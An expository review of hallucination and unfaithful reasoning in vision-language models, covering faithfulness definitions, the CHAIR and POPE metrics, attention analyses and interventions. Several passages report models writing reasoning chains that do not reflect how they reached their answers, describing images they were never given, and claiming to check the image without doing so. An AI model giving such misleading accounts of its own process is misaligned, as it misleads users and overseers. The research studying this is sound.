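# Hallucination and unfaithful reasoning in vision-language models: how perceptual faithfulness is measured and how it relates to accuracy

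## Hallucination, perceptual faithfulness and accuracy: the basic distinctions

A vision-language model, also called a multimodal large language model, takes images and text as input and produces text. Such models are used to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and describe medical scans. They sometimes make statements that the image does not support or that it contradicts, which are usually called hallucinations. Many newer models write out reasoning steps before they answer, and these steps can contain hallucinations even when the final answer is correct.

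### From image to answer

Most vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, an alignment network and a language model (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). The encoder turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The alignment network converts these vectors into visual tokens, which the language model can take as input alongside the words of the question. Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, then align the two using captioned images, and finally tune the whole model on questions and instructions about images.

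The language model generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the visual tokens, the question and the text generated so far. It also depends on what the language model learned from text alone, for instance that forks tend to appear near plates. Such an expectation, which exists before the model uses the image, is called a language prior.

If the user adds "think step by step", the model writes a reasoning chain, which is the sequence of steps before the final answer. Developers can also train a model to do this, either on example chains or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A model trained this way is called a reasoning-trained model, and the model it started from is its base model. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) sorts the steps of a chain into two kinds. A perception step is a claim about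 what the image shows. An inference step draws a conclusion from earlier steps and adds no new claim about the image. In 300 chains from a reasoning-trained model with 7 billion parameters, the average chain had 5.7 steps, of which one human annotator counted an average of 3.2 as perception steps and the other 3.4. More than half of a typical chain therefore consists of claims that a person could check against the image.

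### The yellow bicycle

*Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a photograph of a yellow bus, a person on a black bicycle and two cars. The user asks what colour the bicycle is and how many cars are visible. In the paper's transcript, the reasoning chain first states that the bicycle is yellow, then that there are no cars, only a yellow bus and a person riding a bicycle. Two further steps describe the bus and the rider's jacket and jeans, and the final answer is "Yellow and no cars".

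The first two steps both contain hallucinations. Saying there are no cars counts as one because the image contradicts it, even though it adds no made-up detail.

Perceptual faithfulness is the degree to which the perception steps of a chain are true of the image. Uppaal and colleagues call it visual faithfulness. It is low but not zero in the bicycle chain, because the photograph does contain a bus and a rider. Task accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct, regardless of what the chain contains. The answer in the bicycle example is wrong on both counts.

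Behavioural faithfulness is the degree to which the written chain reflects the process that produced the answer. It is harder to establish because that process happens inside the model. Li, Xu and colleagues mention the standard test from earlier work, in which experimenters remove or alter the evidence that the chain cites. If the model used that evidence, its answer should change. In the bicycle example, an experimenter could repaint the bicycle red. If the answer remained "yellow" whatever the colour of the frame, the model had not read the colour from the bicycle, despite the first step of its chain.

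Li, Xu and colleagues classify the bicycle chain as behaviourally faithful because it agrees with the answer. This is weak evidence, since a chain that a model writes to justify an answer it has already reached will also agree with that answer. They report no test of behavioural faithfulness for the bicycle and acknowledge that their work does not directly evaluate this property, so the label is best treated as an assumption.

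### Four combinations, and correctness besides

Li, Xu and colleagues point out that a response can be perceptually faithful without being behaviourally faithful, and vice versa. In the table below, the entry marked "published case" is theirs, and the rest are invented variants on the same photograph. Each row has one example with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, because the two kinds of faithfulness together do not determine whether an answer is correct.

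| Perception steps | Source of the answer | Variant with a right answer | Variant with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | The chain | Steps: black bicycle, two cars. The model answers from them: black, two. | Steps: black bicycle, one car on the left, one on the right, "so three cars". The model answers three. |
| False | The chain | The steps count the bus as a car and miss one real car. The model answers two. | Published case: yellow, no cars. |
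| True | Something other than the chain | Steps: black bicycle. The model would answer "black" even with the bicycle erased, because it expects bicycles to be black. | Steps: black bicycle. The model answers "yellow" under the influence of the bus. |
| False | Something other than the chain | Steps: yellow bicycle. The model answers "black" from a language prior. | Steps: red bicycle. The model answers "yellow" under the influence of the bus. |

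Published cases resemble several of these variants. In the second worked example from Li, Xu and colleagues, the user asks for the next box in a sequence of arrows and dots. The model picks the right option, but its chain describes a right-pointing arrow as pointing up. The researchers say the model "likely" chose by pattern association and composed the explanation afterwards, which would put the case in the last row. Uppaal and colleagues show chains with false perception steps and right answers, and a chain whose perception steps are all true but whose answer is wrong because the inference fails. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes a disconnect close to the third row, in which a model perceives the evidence correctly and then drops or contradicts it while reasoning.

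A model that writes a false perception step may still have registered the object. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) separates two failures that look alike in the model's output. In one, the model ignores the relevant region of the image and guesses. In the other, it attends to the right region but writes an explanation that conflicts with it. Attending to a region does not guarantee that the model reads it correctly, but the distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because better visual perception would help only with the first failure.

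Li, Xu and colleagues do not always separate correctness from behavioural faithfulness. They define behavioural faithfulness in terms of the decision process, and a model need not answer correctly to be faithful. But in their later discussion, their example of a behavioural failure is a model that grounds its observations correctly and then reaches a wrong decision through a reasoning error. If the error appears in the chain and the model followed it, as in the "so three cars" variant, the chain is behaviourally faithful even though the answer is wrong. Their example of behavioural faithfulness is a model that reaches the correct answer through false perception steps, but a correct answer is not evidence that the model used those steps.

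The same mistake affects one of their hypotheses, that behavioural consistency tends to follow when a reasoning chain is faithful to the image. They support it partly with the finding that task accuracy was unchanged. The hypothesis may be right, but accuracy cannot confirm it because it measures only whether answers are correct.

### Two routes to an answer

Uppaal and colleagues give a causal account of how the combinations arise. The model turns the image and the question into hidden features, the internal numerical state from which it generates text. These features can lead to the answer by two routes. In the first, which many evaluations assume, the features produce the chain and the chain produces the answer. In the second, the features produce the answer directly, through a language prior, a spurious correlation or a matched pattern, and the chain is a justification that has no causal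 effect on the answer.

A model writes its chain first and its answer last on either route, so the order of the text doesn't show which route the model took. "Justification" here refers to what caused the answer, not to when the text appeared. The two routes can also mix. In the bicycle case, the hidden features might already favour "yellow" before the first step, and the written word "yellow" might then strengthen that tendency.

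*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that models stronger than the 7-to-8-billion-parameter ones Li, Xu and colleagues tested can also answer without relying on the image. The researchers gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and did not mention that the images were missing. The models kept on average 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. They also described the absent images in detail, and the researchers noticed no difference between these descriptions and descriptions of real images. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its performance fell. Asadi and colleagues call this behaviour "mirage" and reserve "hallucination" for false detail added to an input that exists.

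Some of the retained accuracy must be luck on multiple-choice items, and the experiment shows only that a model can answer without an image, not how often it does so without using an image it has been given. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) narrows this gap a little by observing that models often give plausible answers to a blank image or an unrelated scan. When the relevant image is present, *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges, the output alone cannot reveal whether the answer came from it. As a proxy, its method compares each answer with the one the model gives when the image is removed.

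### Measures from before reasoning chains

Researchers first measured hallucination in captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has a version per object and a version per sentence:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\{\text{hallucinated objects}\}|}{|\{\text{all objects mentioned}\}|} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{|\{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}\}|}{|\{\text{all sentences}\}|}$$

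CHAIR matches the words of a caption to 80 object categories from MSCOCO, a collection of annotated photographs, and compares them with the objects that human annotators labelled or mentioned. One model described a woman talking on a phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph showed no bench. One of the three objects in the caption was false, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> was 0.33. The caption still scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, than a rival that left the bench out. Across the models Rohrbach and colleagues tested on the usual split of the data, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object. The models that hallucinated more also tended to make the same mistakes as a text-only language model would, which was early evidence for the role of language priors.

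CHAIR would count no hallucinated objects in the reasoning chain about the bicycle, because bicycle, bus, person and car are all among its 80 categories and all appear in the photograph. Because CHAIR matches words, it would count even "no cars" as a correct mention of a car.

Five years later, Li, Du and colleagues found that CHAIR was unstable on vision-language models. When they asked LLaVA, an early open model, for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the share of its captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. They proposed POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which replaces the caption with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are present. POPE picks the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear with the ones in the picture.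 InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, had an F1 score of 89.3 on the random questions and 78.5 on the questions about objects that often appear together, which were the hardest. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model confirms.

POPE's F1 also varied much less than CHAIR when Li, Du and colleagues reworded the prompts for LLaVA, which they took as proof of stability. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in their main test, and a model that almost always gives the same answer will get nearly the same score however the prompts are worded. Always answering "yes" to a balanced set gives an F1 of 66.7, and LLaVA averaged 67.4 over the reworded prompts.

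Both measures remain in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports CHAIR, and *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) examines several ways evaluators extract the "yes" or "no" from a model's output. POPE could expose the error about the missing cars in the bicycle photograph if the model repeated it when asked about them directly, but it could not expose the colour error because it covers only whether objects exist.

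Neither measure was designed for reasoning chains. An answer-level score such as POPE's compares only the final answer with the correct one, so every chain that ends in the same answer gets the same score, and better questions would not change this. If the user had asked only whether anyone in the photograph was riding a bicycle, the model could have written the same false steps about the colour and the cars, answered "yes" and scored full marks. To detect those steps, an evaluator has to examine the chain itself. The FaithEvi measure of Li, Xu and colleagues does this by confirming the objects the chain names, while Uppaal and colleagues have a second model label each perception step for their Unfaithful Perception Rate.

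### Hallucination as a consequence

Li, Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is a manifestation of broader unfaithful reasoning, and that work on POPE and similar benchmarks wrongly treats it as "an isolated failure mode". In their view, a model makes false statements about an image because its reasoning has departed from what it perceives, so fixing hallucination requires addressing the reasoning.

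The thesis that unfaithful reasoning explains hallucination is testable only if "unfaithful reasoning" refers to a process, such as a language prior overriding the visual tokens, or later steps building on earlier text without returning to the image. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because a false perception step is by definition both a hallucination and a lapse of perceptual faithfulness. If the term refers to such a process, hallucination should increase as the model relies more on its own text, and checking perception steps as the model writes them should reduce it. A better vision encoder alone should leave much of the problem in place.

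Reasoning chains can't be the only cause of hallucination, since the captioning models of 2018 hallucinated without writing any. Text-based expectations may still displace visual evidence with or without a chain, and reasoning may give them more opportunities to do so. The main rival explanation is that the model never had the right visual information. Uppaal and colleagues list weak vision encoders and narrow training data among the causes of hallucination, but they consider the dominance of language over vision the most common one.

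The yellow bicycle error could have come from either linguistic association or faulty perception. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute it to linguistic association, but they also trace the colour to a yellow bus nearby in the image. A vision encoder that mixed up the colours of neighbouring objects would have led to the same sentence.

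## How false statements about the image enter the reasoning

The yellow bicycle error may have occurred because the visual tokens never carried the right colour, or because they carried it and the model wrote something else while generating its chain. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, show an example of each in reasoning-trained models. In the first, called visual misrecognition, a model misses fine detail and counts four people as three. In the second, called reasoning bias, a model increasingly follows language priors as its chain proceeds and overlooks earlier visual evidence.

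Hallucination results from reasoning only when reasoning bias causes it. If the visual tokens were wrong from the start, the reasoning chain repeats an error that a one-word answer would also have contained.

### What each explanation predicts

If false perception steps come from errors in encoding the image, they should cluster on details that are hard to make out, such as small objects in crowded scenes. They should be about as common at the start of a reasoning chain as at the end, and the model should make the same mistakes when it answers without a chain. A sharper image or a better vision encoder should reduce these errors, but making the model attend more to the same faulty visual tokens should not.

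If the reasoning chain causes the errors, false steps should become more common as the chain gets longer, and a model that answers correctly without a chain should sometimes answer incorrectly with one. The model's hidden states should still contain the correct detail when it writes the false one, so increasing the influence of the visual tokens at that point should remove the error without changing the encoder.

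Both explanations can be true, whether of different errors or of the same one, because a model that represents a detail vaguely can rely more on its language prior. *SPD-Faith Bench*, which asks models to compare two nearly identical photographs, offers mixed evidence for this. As the difference between the photographs shrank, the three proprietary models it tested contradicted themselves more often, but several open models did so less often.

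### Visual attention falls as the chain grows

Most of the evidence for the second explanation comes from measuring attention. A language model is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. When the model generates a token, each head assigns weights that sum to one across the tokens so far. A token's weight determines how much of its information goes into the head's output. Researchers measure visual attention by adding up the weights on the visual tokens.

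Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked attention during generation in eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families. On all four image benchmarks, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. This decline appeared at every model size, although the most image-focused heads tended to put more weight on the image in larger models.

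Some of this decline occurs because each head divides a fixed total attention weight among more tokens as the response grows. By the 200th generated token, there are 200 more tokens than at the start, so attention to the image would fall even in a head that spread its weight evenly. Sammani and Deligiannis also found that the highest visual attention of any head in any layer fell. This makes it less likely that a few heads stay on the image while the average falls, but the growing number of tokens could contribute to the fall in the maximum as well.

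*SPD-Faith Bench* describes an additional, earlier loss in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from 2025. In the shallow layers, the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) receives too much of the attention. The share left for the visual tokens then shrinks over the reasoning steps.

Low visual attention late in a chain is not necessarily a fault. If the early steps have recorded everything the question requires, the later inference steps can work from the text. The decline in attention should produce hallucinations mainly when a model makes new claims about the image late in the chain. The decline probably did not cause the yellow bicycle error, which came in the first step, when visual attention is usually near its peak. A language prior could still have caused it.

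### Reasoning-trained models attend less to the image

Liu and colleagues compared a reasoning-trained model with its non-reasoning counterpart, layer by layer. The reasoning-trained model gave less weight to visual tokens, particularly in the deeper layers, and more to the user's instruction. Its visual attention was also sparse and scattered, whereas the non-reasoning model's attention gradually concentrated on the relevant parts of the image. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reduction in the weight given to visual tokens when comparing reasoning-trained models with Qwen2.5-VL on 300 MSCOCO photographs.

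These comparisons do not show whether visual attention falls because of the training or because the model writes a chain. Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* that reasoning-trained models attend less to the image when they write a chain than when they answer directly, which suggests that the chain accounts for at least part of the reduction. Chains contain more text than direct answers, though, so dilution is again a possible reason.

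Liu and colleagues tested eight reasoning-trained models, all of which hallucinated more on perception benchmarks than the Qwen2.5-VL models they started from. Each reasoning-trained model begins with the same vision encoder as its base model, so an encoder that could never resolve the relevant details would affect both equally and could not explain the difference. Unless the further training damaged the encoder, the extra errors must arise after the encoder has turned the image into visual tokens.

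### Associative steps

A gradual decline in attention affects all the later tokens, so it does not explain why a model makes a false statement in one step and a true one in the next. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) examined the kind of thinking in each step. They asked R1-Onevision-7B, a reasoning-trained model, to describe photographs in detail. They then split its reasoning chains into segments, and GPT-5 labelled each one as normal or as "divergent thinking", which proceeds by association. For example, a segment that moves from a laid table to the guests who must be about to arrive would be divergent. Three graduate-level annotators checked the labels.

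The hallucination rate in divergent segments was about five times that in normal ones. This is consistent with language priors producing the false statements, because a model making associations moves from what the image shows to what usually accompanies it. However, the labelling could account for part of the gap, since a segment may look associative because it mentions things missing from the photograph. Ma and colleagues also call divergent thinking a unique cause of hallucination in models that write reasoning chains, but captioning models from 2018 already added objects that usually appear with those in the image, without writing any chain.

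To find divergent steps automatically, Ma and colleagues devised a score called visual entropy. For each of the $m$ visual tokens, they use the model's output layer to estimate the probability $p_i(y)$ that visual token $i$ would produce the word $y$. The score for the word is

$$E(y) = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(y)\,\log p_i(y)}{\log m}$$

High entropy normally means that support for a word is spread across the whole image, while low entropy means that it comes from a few places. Divergent segments had higher scores than normal ones, and a simple statistical model could reliably predict the labels from the scores.

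However, the published formula computes an entropy from the probabilities of one word at different visual tokens, and these do not have to add up to one, as a true entropy requires. Unless the researchers rescale the probabilities first, a word that no part of the image suggests will score close to zero, when the method needs it to score high.

### Uncertain transitions

Qian and colleagues place the weak points at connecting words such as "however" and "therefore", which they call cognitive bifurcation points. They drew on 700 questions from RealWorldQA, which covers everyday scenes, and 1,000 from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning with images. At each position $t$ in the chain they measured how uncertain the model was about the next token:

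$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, and the sum runs over the model's vocabulary. This entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Visual entropy instead measures how a word's support is spread over the image.

Qian and colleagues counted a position as high-entropy if its entropy $H(t)$ exceeded 1.0. More than 70% of connecting words met this threshold, and over 70% of errors came immediately after one of these words. Hallucination was three times as frequent around connecting words as in descriptive passages.

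Visual attention was unusually low at the same points. The difference between true and hallucinated tokens was largest in layers 11 to 20, where hallucinated tokens had weaker and more diffuse visual attention. In one example with the same image and preceding text, the hidden states for the correct word "Town" and the hallucinated word "Sea" were similar in the early layers and separated after layer 11.

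The models rarely recovered from these errors. They reconsidered spontaneously in 4 of 63 cases and corrected themselves in 8 of 72 when prompted to reflect. Even when a model wrote "Let me check", its visual attention did not rise again. A model's statement that it is checking the image is therefore weak evidence that it has done so.

Uncertainty and hallucination may be linked simply because difficult questions probably lead to more hesitation, more connecting words and more errors, whether or not the hesitation causes the errors. A model might also write "however" because its earlier text already conflicts with the image. An unclear detail in the image would also raise the model's uncertainty, so the link is consistent with an error in perception.

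### Diverging hidden states in deep layers

*SPD-Faith Bench* looks for the source of contradictions further up the network. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the result and stores much of what the model learned in training. The researchers asked a model whether two photographs were the same and then, in a separate run, whether they were different. They compared the hidden states from the two runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

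When the model contradicted itself, the similarity between the two runs dropped sharply in the deep layers. The attention layers behaved similarly in faithful and unfaithful cases, but the feed-forward layers changed the hidden states far more in the unfaithful ones. The researchers conclude that feed-forward layers can lead a model to hallucinate when visual evidence is weak.

The drop in similarity alone is weak evidence for a cause. Deep layers largely determine the next word, so two responses that describe the same photographs differently must differ somewhere in those layers. The difference between the attention and feed-forward parts is more informative because it suggests where the change happens, but it does not show that the feed-forward parts add learned expectations.

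Qian and colleagues locate the failure in the middle layers and describe the deep layers as relatively stable, which seems to conflict with this result. The two findings are compatible if the middle layers fail to pass on the visual evidence and the deep layers then rely on learned expectations instead. Qian and colleagues propose a sequence of this kind, but neither study traces a single error through both stages.

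### Perceptual blindness and perception-reasoning dissociation

*SPD-Faith Bench* distinguishes perceptual blindness, in which a model does not attend to the relevant region of the image, from perception-reasoning dissociation, in which it attends to the right region but describes it wrongly. The paper tells the two apart by comparing a map of where the model's attention goes with a map of which regions activate the tokens it writes.

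A fault in perception can look like either perceptual blindness or dissociation, so dissociation does not always indicate a fault in the reasoning chain. For example, if the encoder had blended the colour of the bus into the bicycle, a model that attended closely to the bicycle would still call it yellow.

The cause of perceptual blindness is equally ambiguous. A model may fail to attend to a region because the encoder registered nothing unusual there, or because its own text drew attention away from a detail the encoder captured well. *SPD-Faith Bench* attributes perceptual blindness to the decline of visual attention during reasoning, which would make it a fault in the reasoning chain. Its main analysis gives examples of both failures but does not count how often each occurs.

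### What happens when researchers intervene

Attention weights are correlational evidence. A head can attend to a token without affecting the answer, and information from the image can reach a late token indirectly, through the text in between. To test a causal claim, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect.

Sammani and Deligiannis let each model generate 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens, then deleted all the visual tokens from its memory and had it finish without them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the models on some of the benchmarks. WeMath contains math problems, LogicVista contains visual logic puzzles, and HallusionBench tests for visual illusions and hallucinations.

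| Model and benchmark | No deletion | After 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, LogicVista | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B, LogicVista | 55.1 | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, HallusionBench | 74.6 | 72.7 | 74.7 | 74.2 | 74.6 |
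| Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 |

Deleting the visual tokens early badly hurt performance on the logic puzzles, so these tokens matter causally at the start. The recovery when deletion came after 200 tokens means less than it appears to, because many answers had already ended by then. Qwen3-VL-4B's answers on HallusionBench averaged 109 tokens, so the later deletions rarely took place. Deletion after 50 tokens is a better test because it affected more than half of the HallusionBench answers, and Qwen3-VL-8B's score did not drop. Qwen3-VL-32B, however, still lost 4 points on LogicVista when the visual tokens were deleted after it had written 300 tokens, so it was evidently still using the image despite the general decline in attention.

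Some visual information remains after the deletion. The question comes after the image in the model's input, so the question's stored representations already contain some information from the image, as do those of the text generated before the deletion.

The experiment also measured accuracy, but not whether the individual steps were true. Deleting the image cannot easily show that underuse of the image causes hallucination. If a model already makes little use of the image late in its chain of reasoning, removing the image will change little, whether the underuse is harmless or causes the model's errors. A better test is to increase the image's influence and count the false statements.

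Sammani and Deligiannis came closer to testing for hallucination by removing the visual tokens from only the upper layers throughout the reasoning chain. Removing them from the last five layers made little difference, but removing them from the last 15 reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on WeMath from 72.3% to 52.1%. On HallusionBench, the same change lengthened Qwen3-VL-4B's answers from an average of 109 tokens to 268 and reduced its accuracy from 74.6% to 68.0%. The researchers suggest that the model compensated for the missing evidence with more reasoning and invented content. This would fit the second explanation, but they did not check the content of the longer answers.

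Ma and colleagues intervened in the opposite direction. Their remedy lowers the probability of words with high visual entropy whenever a step looks divergent:

$$\hat{p}_t(y) = p_t(y)\cdot e^{-\alpha E(y)}$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 0.75, and a step counted as divergent if its visual entropy exceeded 0.5. The experiment applied the intervention to different sets of steps in PixelReasoner-7B, another reasoning-trained model. The two CHAIR columns give hallucination percentages, so lower is better.

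| Steps with the intervention | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 7.8 | 62.6 |
| Normal steps only | 21.8 | 7.7 | 62.7 |
| Divergent steps only | 15.4 | 5.3 | 64.0 |
| All steps | 16.1 | 5.7 | 61.4 |

Intervening in divergent steps reduced CHAIR<sub>s</sub> by 30% without changing the vision encoder. The visual tokens therefore already contained enough information to prevent at least some of the hallucinations, which supports the second explanation. Mentioning fewer objects can also lower CHAIR, but this is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, because accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions also rose by about 2 points.

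The comparison with normal steps is weaker evidence that divergent thinking is the cause. The penalty grows with visual entropy, which is low in normal steps by definition, so the penalty would have little effect on them in any case. When the researchers applied it everywhere, accuracy on MathVista fell by 1.2 points, possibly because inference steps often need words that the image doesn't directly support.

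During the same divergent steps, Ma and colleagues also replaced their penalty with PAI, an older method that increases attention to the image. CHAIR<sub>s</sub> fell from 22.0 to 19.6. This is the most direct evidence here that low visual attention causes some hallucinations, but the penalty's effect was more than twice as large. Either low attention is only part of the problem or PAI is an imperfect way to correct it.

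Qian and colleagues changed attention through training with V-STAR, which rewards Qwen2.5-VL-7B for attending to the image in layers 11 to 20 at high-entropy points and trains it to reconsider after connecting words. On MMHalu, a hallucination benchmark where higher scores are better, the original model scored 3.50 and a version rewarded only for correct answers scored 3.81. The version with the attention reward scored 3.92, the version with reflection training 3.99, and the version with both 4.12.

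Training without an attention reward thus achieved most of the improvement from 3.50 to 3.92. The attention reward made a much larger difference on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, where accuracy was 67.3% with it and 62.4% with the answer reward alone. This suggests that more visual attention helps the model solve problems, but it is weaker evidence about why models hallucinate. Training also changes many things besides attention, and the reflection reward depends partly on visual attention, so the comparison does not isolate one cause.

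Liu and colleagues intervened on hidden states to make chains longer. They averaged the hidden states $S^{\ell}$ at each layer $\ell$ over long chains and over short chains, and used the difference to steer the model:

$$d^{\ell} = S^{\ell}_{\text{long}} - S^{\ell}_{\text{short}}, \qquad S^{\ell}_{\text{steered}} = S^{\ell} + \alpha\, d^{\ell}$$

Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the chain, reduced visual attention and shifted weight towards the user's instruction. In the researchers' example, the unsteered model correctly reported a grey wall, whereas the steered model attended less to the image. If a model reports a detail correctly at its normal chain length, its encoder must have captured that detail. But steering changes length, attention and the hidden states at once, so it does not show that the loss of attention is responsible for hallucination. The researchers use steering to study chain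 length and do not propose it as a remedy for hallucination.

SAGE, the remedy from *SPD-Faith Bench*, has a similar limitation because it combines three changes. It raises visual attention, dampens the feed-forward layers and changes how the model selects words.

The claim that false statements in the chain cause false answers has less support from interventions. Ma and colleagues found a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination rates in the chain and in the answer. They also found that, of the attention answer tokens gave to the image and the chain combined, less than 4% went to the image. In two reasoning-trained models, MM-Eureka and R1-Onevision, Fang and colleagues found that most answers contained a hallucination when the chain did, and almost none did when the chain had no hallucinations. They describe this as a causal analysis, but it compares cases that the models produced on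 their own, so a confusing photograph could have caused the errors in both the chain and the answer. Their remedy, C3PO, first trains models on shortened chains, then trains them to prefer corrected chains over flawed ones.

Together, the interventions support a limited version of the second explanation. Strengthening the influence of visual tokens the model already has removes some hallucinations, but most remain, and these could come from either source. To separate the two, researchers could train a simple classifier to predict the bicycle's true colour from the hidden states just before the model writes "yellow". None of these studies reports such a test. Their interventions on hallucination cover open models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the deletion experiment extends to 38 billion. All of these experiments require access to a model's internal states, which developers of closed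 models generally do not give to outside researchers.

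## What longer reasoning does to perception

The studies of attention and hidden states looked inside the model for the cause of false statements. Researchers can also measure the effect of reasoning on a model from its outputs, either by comparing a reasoning-trained model with its base model on questions about what an image shows, or by running one model at several reasoning lengths. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu et al., NeurIPS 2025) does both, and several later papers build on its results or dispute them.

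### Reasoning-trained models against their base models

The eight reasoning-trained models that hallucinated more than their Qwen2.5-VL base models had 3 or 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks (MMVP, MMEval-Pro and VMCBench) and two with open-ended questions (Bingo and MMHalu). Because hallucination increased at both sizes, they attribute the increase to "the reasoning paradigm itself". The result makes it unlikely that the increase is specific to one model size, but it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

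Liu and colleagues also compared models trained only with reinforcement learning to models first trained to imitate example reasoning chains (supervised training) and then trained with reinforcement learning. On four perception benchmarks, the base model scored highest, the models with reinforcement learning alone came next, and those with both stages came last. The researchers suggest that imitation teaches rigid, redundant reasoning. In their example, OpenVLThinker, which had both stages, produces a long reasoning chain about a photograph of a shoe and wrongly concludes that the shoe is already tied. Ocean-R1, trained with reinforcement learning alone, produces a shorter chain and avoids the mistake.

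Different developers trained these models on different data, so the ranking may reflect the data as much as the method. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their information about the data came from technical reports and public documentation, and that they did not retrain any models under controlled conditions. They also note that every model they tested was built on Qwen2.5-VL.

The loss is less uniform on benchmarks that need some reasoning as well as perception. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* that the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 50.0 on HallusionBench, while three reasoning-trained models of the same size scored 52.5 (R1-OneVision), 54.7 (VLAA-Thinker) and 49.5 (Vision-R1). On MMStar, which also tests both skills, Vision-R1 scored well above the base model and the other two scored below it. Better reasoning may offset worse perception on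 such questions.

### Changing the length of the chain

A reasoning-trained model differs from its base model both in its weights and in how much it writes. To study length separately, Liu and colleagues varied it within five reasoning-trained models on six benchmarks, using three methods:

- A token budget sets a hard limit on how many tokens of reasoning the model can generate.
- Appending "Wait" to a partial chain makes the model continue reasoning.
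- Steering shifts the hidden states, as described earlier, with a strength $\alpha$ between −0.15 and 0.15.

With all three methods, accuracy rose with reasoning length up to a point and then fell. The peak came at short or moderate lengths on MMHalu and at longer lengths on MathVista.

However, the plotted results extend to 600 tokens for reasoning tasks but only 300 for perception tasks. A perception peak above 300 tokens could not have appeared, so the gap between the two peaks depends partly on the choice of range. The decline after the perception peak is better evidence than the gap because it occurs within the plotted range.

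Each method also changes something besides length. A token budget can cut off a chain of reasoning before it finishes, which would lower accuracy at short lengths even if perception were unchanged. For steering, the researchers sorted the model's responses to the test benchmark into long and short ones. Long responses probably go with hard questions, so steering may also push the model towards the state it is in when it answers hard questions. The steering experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it does intervene on the model, so the criticism in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) that the study is mainly correlational is too strong for this experiment.

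Liu and colleagues also tested an empty reasoning chain, which they call Zerothink. Accuracy on both perception and reasoning tasks fell well below its level at normal lengths. If the chain were the only reason these models perceive worse than their base models, emptying it should have helped. Either the training had also weakened the models' direct answers, or an empty chain was too unlike anything in their training.

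### RH-Bench and RH-AUC

The best reasoning length differs between tasks, so testing a model at only one length can overstate or understate its ability. Liu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, RH-Bench, and a measure, RH-AUC (reasoning, hallucination, area under the curve), that combines results from several lengths.

RH-Bench has 500 reasoning questions from MathVision, MathVista, MMMU and ScienceQA, and 500 perception questions from MMHalu, MMVP, HallusionBench and VMCBench. The evaluation checks the chosen option on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o grades the open-ended answers. For perception questions, GPT-4o scores them from 0 to 6, and a score below 3 counts as a hallucination.

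For each chain length $T$, $R_T$ is the model's accuracy on the reasoning questions and $H_T$ its accuracy on the perception questions, so a high $H_T$ means few hallucinations. The researchers rescale both so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. They then sort the $n$ pairs by reasoning accuracy and compute the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} \frac{R_{i+1} - R_i}{2}\,\left(H_{i+1} + H_i\right)$$

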